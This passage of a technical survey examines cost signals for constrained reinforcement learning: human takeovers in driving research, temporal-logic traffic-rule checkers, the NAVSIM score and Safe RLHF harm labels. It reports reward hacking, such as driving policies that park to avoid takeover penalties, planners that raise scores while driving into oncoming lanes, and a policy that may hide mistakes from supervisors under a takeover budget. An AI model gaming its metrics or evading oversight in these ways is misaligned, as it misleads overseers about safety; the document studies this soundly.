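The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two actions, so the cost ranges from 0 when they point in the same direction to 2 when they point in opposite directions. An action can be written as a pair of numbers for steering and pedal, where a negative pedal value means braking. If the policy accelerates with (0, 0.8) and the person brakes with (0, −0.8), the cost is 2. If the person instead swerves with (0.8, 0), the cost is 1.

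This formula ignores how strong the actions are. A policy that brakes gently with (0, −0.1) when the person brakes fully with (0, −1) receives zero cost, even if gentle braking would have caused a crash. Later steps of a takeover also add no cost, because the person is driving by then, so the total for a ten-second takeover is no higher than for a half-second one.

HACO trained in about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps, and the person drove for about 27% of those steps. On new maps, the policy completed 83% of drives, with 0.79 collisions per drive. After a million training steps, a Lagrangian method that received the simulator's exact collision cost completed 73% of drives, with 0.72 collisions per drive.

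HACO also had far fewer collisions during training, about 30 compared with 1,840 for the Lagrangian method, but most of that difference comes from its shorter training. Per thousand steps, HACO had 1.0 collisions and the Lagrangian method had 1.8. Thirty collisions in 50 minutes shows that takeovers failed to prevent a good deal of danger, even with an attentive person at the wheel.

*HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) extended this method with a second cost for disturbing the traffic behind. Its safety argument assumes that the supervisor has at most a small probability of failing to take over when the policy chooses an unsafe action, but Huang, Sheng and colleagues did not measure that probability. Each training run had about 30 collisions, even though the supervisor had seven years of driving experience. Someone supervising a car on a long commute would probably fail to take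 over more often.

### When the cost falls on the wrong action

Drivers need time to react, so the policy may already have corrected its mistake when the driver takes over. Suppose the car accelerates towards a stationary vehicle for a second and then starts to brake. The driver, reacting to the acceleration, takes over 0.3 seconds after the braking starts. A flat cost of 1 per takeover would penalize the braking, which was the right action.

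Li and colleagues chose the cosine cost partly for this reason. The policy and the person are both braking at takeover, so the cost is close to 0 and the policy isn't punished for a correct action. But the acceleration that alarmed the person isn't assigned a cost either. The cosine cost therefore replaces a false alarm with a missed violation, which harms learning less but is no more accurate as a count of dangerous events.

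A value function can in principle trace a delayed cost to the action that caused it. With a discount factor of 0.99 and steps of 0.1 seconds, an action two seconds before a takeover is assigned 82% of the takeover's cost. Every action in between is assigned at least as much, whether or not it made the takeover more likely. The algorithm can identify which actions mattered only by comparing many similar situations in which the policy acted differently, and an hour of driving with one supervisor provides few such situations.

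When Li and colleagues replaced the cosine cost with a flat +1 per takeover, the policy learned to stay at its starting point and completed no test drives. Huang and colleagues later got a similar result with their own method. They write that the car never moved in the tests, but their table gives a success rate of 2%, so it must have reached a few destinations. Both groups suggest that badly timed takeovers are the reason. If driving brings penalties at moments that seem arbitrary, the policy can avoid them most easily by not moving.

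The parked cars had 0.42 and 0.44 collisions per drive, compared with 0.79 and 0.76 for the full methods. A designer who looked only at the cost would have chosen the useless policy, as with the racing car that barely left the start. Each of these tests was a single training run, so they show that a flat cost can lead to parking but are weak evidence about how often it does.

Rewarding progress makes parking less attractive. *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) subtracts 10 points at the first step of a takeover, the same as for a collision. The policy also earns 10 points for completing the task and, in a left-turn task, loses points at every step for deviating from 5 metres per second.

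As the formula is written, the penalty for standing still is 5 points per 0.1-second step, so two steps carry the same penalty as a takeover. This strongly encourages the policy to move, but it also penalizes waiting one second for a gap in traffic as much as five takeovers. With a budget, designers would not have to guess how to weigh standing still against takeovers.

### Takeovers as help

The person's demonstrations can also give the policy a reason to cause takeovers. HACO's value function assigns high values to the person's actions and passes some of that value back to the situations that came before, so a situation in which the person is about to take over can have a high value too. Li and colleagues warn that the policy may learn to provoke takeovers, for example by heading off the road when the car is near the edge.

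They tested this by removing the takeover cost. The resulting policy drove straight towards the road boundary and completed no test drives. Huang and colleagues again got a similar result, with a success rate of 2%. Both papers interpret this as the policy exploiting the supervisor.

The tests support the weaker conclusion that the policy depended on human takeovers, much as the robot arm's policy depended on its force filter. Nobody could take over during the tests, so heading for the boundary brought no demonstrations. The policy may have learned to provoke takeovers, or it may never have learned to steer back because the person always did so. Comparing how often it approached the boundary with and without a supervisor who could take over would help distinguish the two explanations.

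*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (2021), an earlier paper from the same group as HACO, trains a learner to drive under a guardian that can intervene, with a constraint on the number of interventions. Without this constraint, the learner earns a high reward under supervision but fails to finish the task alone. The method therefore estimates the expected number of future interventions and penalizes that number with a Lagrange multiplier.

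The usual multiplier update can oscillate and overshoot, so the method replaces it with a PID controller, a standard engineering device that responds to the current excess, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The guardian is a trained policy that doesn't get tired or distracted, so the work shows how to constrain interventions when the overseer is more consistent than a human driver.

HACO drops the multiplier and subtracts the expected takeover cost, scaled by a fixed weight. Li and colleagues describe this as constrained optimization, but their objective contains no budget.

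The supervisor's habits also affect what the policy learns. When the supervisor took over less often but for longer, HACO's success rate was only 39.7%. Li and colleagues also found that their policies drove slowly and yielded often, because people tend to rescue a car by slowing it down. A budget of, say, two takeovers per hour would therefore mean something different with a nervous supervisor than with a relaxed one.

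### Separating policy failures from casual takeovers

In a simulator the supervisor is there to train the policy. On the road, drivers take over for their own reasons, and developers have to work out afterwards which takeovers point to a fault. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, analysed 2,843 disengagements from tests in Beijing and Guangzhou. Their method looks for another road user who did something unusual before the takeover:

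1. A neural network, trained on the situations that the driving policy met in its own training, predicts where each nearby road user will be one second later.
2. The program draws 1,000 such predictions and fits a probability distribution to them.
3. If the road user's actual position has a probability below 0.01%, the program counts the movement as unusual.
4. Working back from the takeover, the program finds when each road user's unusual behaviour began. If it finds none, it classifies the takeover as casual and discards it.

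For example, a pedestrian who the network predicts will wait may suddenly speed up and cross. The program would treat the moment of acceleration as when the reason for the takeover began. Zhou and colleagues justify the method by pointing out that learned policies tend to fail in situations unlike those in their training.

The filter was tested on 2,400 frames of normal driving, each treated as a casual takeover. It found nothing unusual in 92.5% of them, or 99.7% under the assumption that only road users within 20 metres could cause a takeover. In 600 simulated frames where the perception system had overlooked rubbish on the road, the filter correctly found no fault in the driving policy in 94.7%.

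These tests show that the filter rarely flags ordinary traffic, but they don't show that the takeovers it discards are harmless. None of the 2,400 frames came from a real casual takeover. The filter will also usually discard a case where the car brakes too late for a pedestrian who crosses as expected, because no road user has done anything unusual. Making the filter better at recognising ordinary traffic would make it discard such policy failures more reliably.

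Longer recordings are also more likely to contain a wrongly flagged frame. If 7.5% of ordinary frames are wrongly flagged and errors are independent, a recording with ten frames has a 54% chance of at least one flag. The filter would then keep some failures in ordinary traffic and wrongly attribute them to a road user. The 20-metre rule reduces the chance of a false flag to about 3%, so the filter would discard nearly all such failures.

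Autonomous vehicles can fail in ordinary traffic. *DTCCL* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies takeovers on autonomous buses and describes two such failures. In one, the bus's software planned to drive through a red light that its cameras had correctly detected. In the other, the bus moved too far left while overtaking a slow vehicle and came close to a guardrail. Neither case seems to involve unusual behaviour by anyone else.

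Yang and colleagues used a different filter. They replayed each takeover in a simulator with the original policy in control and kept the 756 cases in which it consistently failed. This filter can identify a bus that runs a red light in normal traffic. But it can discard a real failure that the simulator doesn't reproduce, and it relies on the simulator to detect failures.

The policy was then trained to imitate the drivers' corrections and to distinguish safe variations of each scene from unsafe ones. It scored 69.66 on a combined measure of safety, comfort and progress, compared with 44.56 for the original policy and 51.53 for a policy trained by imitation alone.

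### How late takeovers are

Zhou and colleagues use the start of the unusual behaviour to build new training scenes in CARLA, another driving simulator. In some episodes the pedestrian or car repeats its recorded behaviour. In others it stops following the recording before the unusual behaviour starts and reacts normally, so the policy can learn to handle the danger without driving too cautiously around every pedestrian. The policy trains on an ordinary reward that includes a collision penalty, with no cost budget.

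The tests were 100 reconstructed cases of a pedestrian or cyclist rushing across the road, fewer than 5% of which were used for training. A policy passed a test if it neither collided nor got stuck. The improved policy passed 82% of the tests and had no collisions in the other 18%. A policy trained on simple replays of the recordings passed 55% and collided in the other 45%.

The training scene had to start at the right moment. With a randomly chosen start, the policy passed only 49% of tests and got stuck in 39%. This resembles the parked cars in MetaDrive, where poorly timed blame also made the policy reluctant to move. When Zhou and colleagues started the scene at the takeover itself, the policy hardly improved, because the mistake had already happened and there was little left to learn.

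Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, tried to correct for this delay in data from production vehicles. The cars drove in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai while drivers or safety testers supervised. Each car saved data from the 30 seconds before a takeover and the 30 seconds after it. After removing damaged recordings, the researchers had 11,162 segments.

Many of these takeovers had little to do with danger. Navigation accounted for 35.8% of the raw takeovers, lane changes for 33.5% and obstacle avoidance for 22.3%. If each takeover had a cost of 1, missing a planned right turn would count as much as driving towards a street cleaner. A software update that fixed every navigation error and nothing else would reduce the total cost by more than a third, possibly without making the car any safer.

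The driving model plans a path for the next six seconds and updates it ten times a second. Imitating a recording that starts shortly before a takeover would teach it to repeat the car's mistake. If the driver brakes two seconds into the recording, the first two seconds of the path show that mistake, and the driver's correction comes only afterwards.

Ren and colleagues therefore create copies of the path in which the correction happens earlier. If $p(s)$ is the car's recorded position $s$ seconds from now, the shifted path is

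$$\tilde p(s)=p(s+\Delta)-p(\Delta),\qquad \Delta = 0.5,\ 1,\ 1.5,\ 2 \text{ or } 2.5\ \text{seconds}.$$

The subtraction makes the new path start from the car's current position. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the driver brakes two seconds from now, after 20 metres. With a shift of 1.5 seconds, the braking starts after half a second, or 5 metres.

This works well for braking but not for every manoeuvre. At the same speed, a right turn that starts 2.5 seconds early starts 25 metres before the junction, and some of the shifted paths did leave the drivable area. The researchers therefore added the model's own 32 plans and three randomly altered versions of each, so they had to choose among more than a hundred paths for each scene.

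### Training a scorer on takeovers

A second network, the scorer, makes that choice. It gives each path a score based on the scene around the car, and it learns from two kinds of data. In normal driving and after a takeover, it learns to give the highest score to the candidate closest to the path the car actually took. In the six seconds before a takeover, this lesson has only a tenth of its usual weight, and the scorer also learns to mark down the recorded path with the loss

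$$\log\!\big(1+e^{\,s^*-\tilde s}\big),$$

where $s^*$ is the recorded path's score and $\tilde s$ is a kind of average score for the alternatives. If the recorded path scores 2 points above that average, the loss is 2.13. If it scores 2 points below, the loss is only 0.13. Training therefore lowers the recorded path relative to the others, without assuming that any particular alternative was right.

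The scorer receives this signal before every takeover, including unnecessary ones. To limit the harm from these, Ren and colleagues replace the recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if another path scores at least 0.1 higher. They replaced about 34% of the paths in that window. The driving model then learns to imitate the chosen paths. When they removed both restrictions, the success rate fell by about two percentage points.

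The researchers tested the models in scenes reconstructed from other takeover recordings, with images that changed as the simulated car moved. The new model succeeded in 81.60% of 587 scenes, compared with 75.30% for a model that directly imitated the recordings and 70.87% for the deployed model.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the largest shifts. In a separate comparison, shifts of up to 1.5 seconds gave a success rate of 75.93%, and adding shifts of 2 and 2.5 seconds raised it to 81.48%. This suggests that many corrections came at least two seconds too late, although the difference might change with another training run.

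These results strongly support using takeover data, but they don't show that the cars would need fewer takeovers. The five types of test scene don't include navigation, the most common reason for a takeover. Other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the car does, so a car that brakes earlier than the original may be hit by a vehicle that would have slowed down in reality. The checks that Ren and colleagues list cover collisions and valid output but not progress, so a car that hesitates too long could still pass.

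The paper also tests training the driving model directly to maximise the scorer's output, which is closer to reinforcement learning with a learned cost. This achieved 77.34%, about four points less than imitating the chosen paths. The paper's explanation is that as the model changes, it starts to produce paths unlike those the scorer learned from, so the scores become less reliable.

In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) train TakeVLA, a driving VLA that describes what it intends to do before it acts. No correct driving action is available for the second before each takeover, so they train the model to produce a warning for that second, such as "Stop now to avoid a collision". They then apply reinforcement learning in reconstructed scenes, penalizing collisions and straying from the expert's path.

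Adding the early warnings raised the average time to collision, a measure of safety margin, from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds. But a rule-based program with full knowledge of the simulator made the takeovers, intervening, for example, if it predicted a collision within a second. The developers therefore knew the reason for every takeover, which they wouldn't with real drivers.

### Could takeovers have a budget?

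Of these methods, only the one with a trained guardian constrains the number of takeovers. The others use takeovers as penalties, preferences or training material, as the table shows.

| Source | Who takes over | What takeovers are used for | Constraint on takeovers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* | Trained policy | Cost with a Lagrange multiplier | Yes |
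| Li and colleagues | Person in a simulator | Cost with a fixed weight, and demonstrations | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Person in a simulator | Cost with a fixed weight, and demonstrations | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Person, or a model of one | Fixed penalty in the reward, and demonstrations | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Drivers in road tests | New simulated training scenes | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Bus drivers | Corrections to imitate, and safe and unsafe examples | No |
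| Ren and colleagues | Drivers and safety testers | Preferences for a scorer that chooses paths to imitate | No |
| Gao and colleagues | Rule-based program | Warnings and actions to imitate, and simulated scenes | No |

Takeovers can be a less reliable sign of danger when they are used as training data than when they are counted against a budget. Developers can discard unnecessary takeovers, or give them less weight, and still train on the rest. A budget depends on the total, so each missed danger and each unnecessary takeover changes how much unsafe driving it permits.

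A budget would also put pressure on the policy to avoid takeovers. It could do this by driving more safely, or by making mistakes that drivers don't notice, such as following the car ahead slightly too closely but very smoothly.

Finally, like the catastrophes in the Atari games, takeovers become rarer as the policy improves. Zhou and colleagues cite an average of 47,000 km per disengagement in the United States. If takeovers occur independently, estimating their rate with a standard error of 20% requires about 25 of them, or nearly 1.2 million km of driving. The Lagrangian method would need that much driving with an unchanged policy for each update of the multiplier. At that level of reliability, a takeover budget is more practical as a test for a finished version of the software than as a cost signal during training.

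## Traffic rules checked by software

Once a driving policy is good, driver takeovers become too rare to guide its training, but a rule checker can assess every moment of a drive. It uses recorded positions and speeds to determine whether the car broke a traffic rule. Someone first has to write the rule as a formula, and how they write it affects what counts as a violation.

### From a law to a formula

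German law requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to be able to stop if it brakes suddenly. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translated this and other motorway rules in four steps:

1. They collected the relevant passages from German traffic law, an international convention and court decisions.
2. They restated each rule precisely in ordinary language, so that lawyers could check it.
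3. They defined predicates, which are yes-or-no statements that software can evaluate from recorded data, such as "the two vehicles are in the same lane".
4. They combined the predicates into a formula in temporal logic, a language for statements about what holds over time.

In simplified notation, the distance rule is

$$\text{always}\big(\text{same lane} \,\wedge\, \text{other car ahead} \,\wedge\, \neg\,\text{recent cut-in} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{gap} > d_{\text{safe}}\big),$$

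where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". The cut-in condition is an exception. If another car cuts in, the driver behind has three seconds to restore the gap, so the checker doesn't blame a driver for someone else's manoeuvre.

The safe gap follows from the stopping distances. A car at speed $v$ travels $v\,t_d$ during the reaction time $t_d$ and then $v^2/2a$ while braking at rate $a$. If the car ahead has speed $u$ and brakes equally hard, the gap must be at least

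$$d_{\text{safe}}=\frac{v^2}{2a}-\frac{u^2}{2a}+v\,t_d .$$

With $v=30$ m/s, $u=25$ m/s, $a=8$ m/s² and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, this comes to $56.3-39.1+9.0=26.2$ m.

The law's wording contains none of these numbers. Maierhofer and colleagues assume braking of 10 m/s² for the car behind and 10.5 m/s² for the car ahead, which gives a gap of 24.2 m. If a wet road limits both cars to 5 m/s², the gap rises to 36.5 m. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) mentions a German rule of thumb of leaving half the speedometer reading in metres, or 54 m at this speed.

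Maierhofer and colleagues ran their checker on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Only 62.9% of the vehicles kept the safe distance, even though the checker assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which suits a computer better than a person and shortens the required distance. About 78% kept to the speed limit, and 37% obeyed every rule in the test. A policy with a cost budget of zero for these rules would therefore have to follow them much more strictly than the drivers around it.

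### How badly a car breaks a rule

These formulas are either true or false. A related language, signal temporal logic, adds a robustness value, which is positive when the car follows the rule and negative when the car breaks it. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) explain the calculation in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*. For a condition such as "gap greater than $d_{\text{safe}}$", robustness is the gap minus $d_{\text{safe}}$. For "A and B", robustness is the smaller of the two values, for "A or B" it is the larger, and for "always" it is the smallest value over the period.

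With a safe gap of 26.2 m, a gap of 30 m has a robustness of 3.8 and a gap of 24 m has −2.2. If a drive contains both, the robustness of "always keep a safe gap" is −2.2. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, turn the robustness $\rho$ into a cost by keeping only its negative part:

$$c=-\min(0,\rho).$$

The drive then costs 2.2, and a drive that keeps the rule costs nothing, however large its margin.

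Because "always" takes only the worst moment, a car that is 2.2 m too close for an instant has the same cost as one that stays there for a minute. Halder and colleagues found that this makes quite different manoeuvres indistinguishable, and added a term for the duration of the violation. For constrained reinforcement learning, it is simpler to add up the shortfall at every step, as in the force cost for robot arms. Ten seconds at 2.2 m too close would then have a cost of 22 metre-seconds. This also gives the learning algorithm a signal at each step. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues point out that for a rule about a whole episode, the robustness partway through is a poor guide to the final result.

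Robustness can also understate a violation when a rule combines different quantities. "If A, then B" means "not A, or B", so its robustness is the larger of the values for "not A" and B. Suppose the car ahead is changing lanes and overlaps the lane by 0.1 m, while the gap is 2.2 m too short. The two values are −0.1 and −2.2, so the rule's robustness is −0.1 and the cost would be 0.1, although the gap is still 2.2 m too short.

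### Errors in perception

The formula is exact, but a car has to estimate the inputs. If the car ahead is travelling at 25 m/s and the perception system estimates 26 m/s, the calculated safe gap falls from 26.2 m to 23.0 m. With a real gap of 24 m, the checker then computes a robustness of +1.0 instead of −2.2 and misses the violation. An estimate of 24 m/s raises the calculated safe gap to 29.3 m, which causes a false alarm if the real gap is 28 m.

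If perception always overestimates the other car's speed by this much, a policy can follow at just over 23 m with a measured cost of zero. The multiplier would never rise, and the car would drive about 3 m too close on every trip. As with the faulty thermometer in the cooling system, only an independent measurement would reveal the error.

Rule checkers have large advantages over human labels. They apply the same standard to every recording, and an engineer can trace each violation to a particular predicate and number. They are also fast; the program by Halder and colleagues evaluates its lane-keeping rule on a three-second plan in less than 2 microseconds. If engineers discover that they assumed the wrong braking rate, they can correct it and rescore every stored drive, whereas they would have to collect human labels again.

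The same formulas can check a decision before the car acts on it. *SanDRA* (2025) uses the German distance rule to verify a language model's driving decisions, because the model may misinterpret rules in its prompt.

### Rule scores as rewards

Some violations become unavoidable before a planner can detect them. For example, a car may start to overtake a long truck and then reach a no-overtaking sign too late to move back. In *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025) train a network, called the critic, to anticipate such violations. A conventional planner proposes paths for the next two seconds and chooses among them using the critic's estimates of future reward from the states along each path. The reward weights the robustness of a traffic rule at 10 and progress towards the destination at 8.

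The researchers used 100 highD scenarios and trained for 20,000 steps on each of three rules: keeping a safe distance, not driving faster than traffic on the left, and staying in the right lane at a no-overtaking sign. The recordings contained no such signs, so they inserted one into each scenario.

Robustness is used here as a reward, not a constraint. The method has no budget or multiplier, so enough progress can make up for a violation. To make the problem constrained, designers could keep progress as the reward, use the negative part of robustness as the cost, and set a budget for that cost.

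The results are training curves and maps of the critic's estimates, with no count of violations. For the distance rule, the critic came to explain about 90% of the variation in reward. In a scenario with a sign at 300 m, its estimates began to fall about 70 m before the sign, while the scores of a planner without learning began to fall only at 50 m. The critic's estimates may have fallen earlier simply because its input covered 100 m, while the planner could detect signs only within 50 m.

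*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) rewards a driving VLA for following three parts of the UK Highway Code, on speed, following distance and giving way. A separate VLM identifies conditions such as a wet road or a waiting pedestrian in the camera image. A logic program then predicts where each possible action would take the car and scores every applicable rule +1 if the car would keep it and −1 if not. The reward is the average of these scores plus a small bonus for each rule kept, minus a penalty for departing from an expert's action. On held-out simulator recordings, the best version raised the share of rule checks passed from 92.9% to 97.6%.

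However, the same kind of check supplied both the training signal and the test result. If the VLM overlooks a pedestrian, the program treats the give-way rule as not applicable, and the mistake affects neither the reward nor the pass rate. The best version never violated the give-way check, but this check only tests whether the car starts to slow down as required. The policy controls throttle and steering and has no brake, so the result doesn't show that the car would stop in time.

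### Vague terms and exceptions

The German rule on following distance applies only "generally". A paper in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) gives convoys and moving off after a stop as examples of exceptions. The paper's partial formula covers only vehicles outside convoys and speeds above 10 m/s (36 km/h). The checker therefore flags only clear violations, but it misses all tailgating at lower speeds, so a policy trained on it would have no incentive to keep its distance in slow traffic.

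Other designers add a tolerance. Manas and colleagues describe one system that allows 5% above the speed limit, to match police enforcement, and another that sets its thresholds from large-scale data on human driving. Both are sensible ways to judge a person, but in training a tolerance in effect raises the limit, and a policy rewarded for progress will tend to drive at 105 km/h where the sign shows 100. Thresholds from human driving also reflect human habits, and more than a third of the vehicles in the German recordings were following too closely. Written rules for a language model's answers raise similar questions of interpretation.

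Designers can also write exceptions into the formula. One framework in the survey by Manas and colleagues forbids crossing a solid line except, with caution, to pass a stalled vehicle. The checker can then distinguish justified crossings from unjustified ones, provided that the perception system can recognise a stalled vehicle. If that system misclassifies a queuing car as stalled, the checker accepts an illegal overtake.

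### When rules conflict

Sometimes every possible action breaks a rule. If a broken-down car blocks the lane, the driver behind has to leave the lane or stay where they are. The most common solution is to add up weighted violations, but Halder and colleagues note that suitable weights vary widely between situations. They rank the rules instead, and in their example avoiding a collision comes first, making progress second and staying in the lane third.

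Their program rounds each violation to a whole-number level and compares plans on the highest-ranked rule first. It considers a lower rule only if the plans tie on all those above it. The rounding matters, because otherwise a plan with violations of 3.005 and 100 would beat one with 3.006 and 2. The program then combines the levels into one number:

$$s = 32\times\text{collision}+4\times\text{lack of progress}+\text{lane departure}.$$

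| Plan | Collision | Lack of progress | Lane departure | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the car and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pass the car but stay out of the lane | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay in the lane and make little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collide | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

Lack of progress has at most six levels above zero and lane departure has at most three, so together they can add no more than 27, which is less than a single collision adds.

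This guarantee applies to comparisons between individual plans, but not to the averages in a CMDP. Suppose one policy collides in one episode out of 100 and otherwise drives perfectly, so its average cost is 0.32. Another never collides but leaves its lane slightly in every episode, for an average cost of 1. The first policy has the lower average cost, even though the ranking puts collisions first. Separate budgets for collisions and lane departures would prevent this. However, a budget for lane departures treats passing a broken-down car the same as cutting a corner, so the checker still needs exceptions.

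Halder and colleagues tested their planner with 12 ranked rules in 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. It took 0.38 seconds per plan on average, which is longer than its time step of 0.2 seconds. The usual method, which optimises one rule after another, took 4.9 seconds and found no solution in 51.3% of scenarios. The tests compared ways of solving the planning problem and did not compare accident rates.

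### Training on a public driving score

NAVSIM, a public benchmark built from recorded traffic, combines several automatic checks into one score. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives the formula for the original version, the PDM Score (PDMS):

$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

NC checks for collisions that are the car's fault, and DAC checks that the car stays within the drivable area. A serious violation of either reduces the whole score to zero. The other terms measure progress (EP), time to collision (TTC) and comfort (C).

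Several developers now use this score as a reward. Even with the multiplication, it doesn't work like a constraint, because training maximises the average over many scenes. Suppose a cautious planner scores 0.90 in every scene, while a bolder one scores 0.95 in 96% of scenes and collides in the other 4%, scoring zero. The bolder planner averages 0.912, so training would favour it. A budget that allowed collisions in at most 1% of scenes would rule it out.

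PDMS also gives no weight to driving on the correct side of the road. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a study by the University of North Texas and Toyota InfoTech Labs, shifted paths sideways into oncoming lanes while keeping the properties that PDMS does score nearly the same. The cars travelled 8.80 m the wrong way on average, and the score changed by only 0.00002.

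They then compared planners before and after reinforcement learning. ReCogDrive and NoRD were trained on PDMS, and Qwen-Drive was trained on a variant of it. In the table, a score of 1 is perfect.

| Planner | PDMS | Correct direction | Lane keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, 2 billion parameters | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 |
| ReCogDrive, 8 billion parameters | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.857 → 0.832 |
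| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.863 → 0.851 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 |

Both ReCogDrive planners raised their scores but got worse at two things the score doesn't measure. The change for Qwen-Drive is small enough to be chance. NoRD improved on every measure, so training on an incomplete score doesn't always cause harm. Zhu and colleagues point out that NoRD started from a lower score and had more room to improve. It also chooses from a fixed set of paths derived from human driving, which may have kept it from learning strange ones.

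The comfort check is too lenient to guide training, since planners failed it in only 0.14% of evaluations. It is also applied after a simulated controller has smoothed the motion. The smaller ReCogDrive planner's paths became more than three times as jittery after training, but its comfort score changed little.

A second version of the benchmark makes driving direction one of the terms that can reduce the score to zero. According to *FPD-Drive* (2026), a car gets full marks for less than 2 m of wrong-way travel, half marks for 2 to 6 m and none beyond that. This would penalize most of the paths in the test by Zhu and colleagues, but a car can travel 1.9 m the wrong way and still get full marks.

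The new version also handles exceptions crudely. *SafeDrive* (2026) explains that if the human driver in the recording failed a check, the planner automatically passes it. This filter is reasonable if the driver left the road to avoid an obstacle. But if the driver ran a red light, the planner can run it too, even at a more dangerous moment. The developers later corrected the filter, and *DriveFuture* (2026) reports scores from before and after the correction separately. A budget based on such a score would mean something different after each software update.

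A planner that scores higher than a person also isn't necessarily a safer driver. *Driving on Registers* (2026) lists a PDMS of 94.8 out of 100 for human drivers, who lost almost all of the other 5.2 points on progress. A planner could therefore outscore them just by making more progress.

Training on rules has produced similar problems outside NAVSIM. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a map of the real city where they eventually want to deploy them. The policies learned to exploit the reward at traffic lights. They also had no incentive to stop at stop signs, which more accurate sensors would not have fixed.

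## Human harm labels and the learned cost model in Safe RLHF

Nobody has a formula for whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, so developers of language models ask people to judge answers and train a network to predict those judgements. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used such a network as the cost in constrained reinforcement learning. They believe they were the first to do this with a language model. Their models are small and dated by now, but researchers still use their formulation and the cost model they released.

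### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a common way to turn a network that merely continues text into an assistant. It usually has three stages:

1. Developers train the language model on example instructions with good answers.
2. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score.
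3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO shifts the language model towards higher scores. A penalty for drifting away from the starting model helps to keep the text readable.

The second stage usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. If answers A and B have scores $R_A$ and $R_B$, people prefer A with probability

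$$\sigma(R_A-R_B),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%.

In CMDP terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next word or piece of a word, and an episode is one answer. The reward model scores only complete answers, so the reward comes at the last step.

A single preference has to combine helpfulness and harmlessness. If a user asks how to shoplift, a detailed plan is more helpful and a refusal is safer. An annotator choosing between them must decide how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, and different annotators will decide differently. Dai and colleagues avoided this by collecting separate judgements of helpfulness, for the reward, and harmlessness, for the cost.

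### Fourteen categories and two rankings

The labelling method comes from a sister project at Peking University, and *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes it in more detail. Annotators first checked each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm: hate speech, discrimination, violence, financial and property crime, privacy violations, drugs and weapons, non-violent unethical behaviour, sexual content, controversial topics and politics, terrorism and organised crime, self-harm, animal abuse, child abuse, and misinformation about ethics, law and safety. They marked the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any category.

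Annotators judged the question and answer together, so a dangerous question with a responsible answer counted as safe. A filter that checks each message separately might reject the question and leave the user without an answer.

In the second stage, annotators saw several answers to one prompt and ranked them twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For harmlessness, they had to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one. The larger of the two released datasets has 333,963 safety labels on 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, and 55% of the labels are "unsafe".

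Dai and colleagues chose about 70 annotators from roughly 200 candidates by requiring at least 90% agreement with the researchers' answers on a test. This makes the labels more consistent but also selects people who share the researchers' view of harm. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators had similar cultural backgrounds and that the data contain few examples of child abuse or animal abuse.

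A different standard would change some labels. In *CourtGuard* (2026), language models debate whether an answer was safe, and a judge model estimates how much the answer would reduce the work of someone planning harm. A reduction of less than 30% counts as a low threat. A general remark about how burglars choose houses might pass this test but fail the BeaverTails test because it concerns property crime.

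### How often annotators agreed

Dai and colleagues report that annotators agreed more often when they judged safety and helpfulness separately (66.53% and 69.00% of the time, respectively) than when they gave a single combined preference (61.65%). Two annotators still disagreed about safety in about a third of cases.

The safety figure seems to refer to rankings. In the larger BeaverTails dataset, annotators agreed on 81.68% of safe/unsafe labels but on only 60.91% of harmlessness rankings. People evidently find it easier to judge whether an answer is harmful than which of two answers is more harmful.

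Disagreement between annotators limits how accurate a cost model can appear. Suppose each annotator ranks a pair correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two annotators then agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, so agreement of 66.53% implies that $p$ is about 0.79. A perfect cost model would therefore match one annotator's ranking only about 79% of the time. The cost models in Safe RLHF matched 74% to 76%, which is close to this ceiling.

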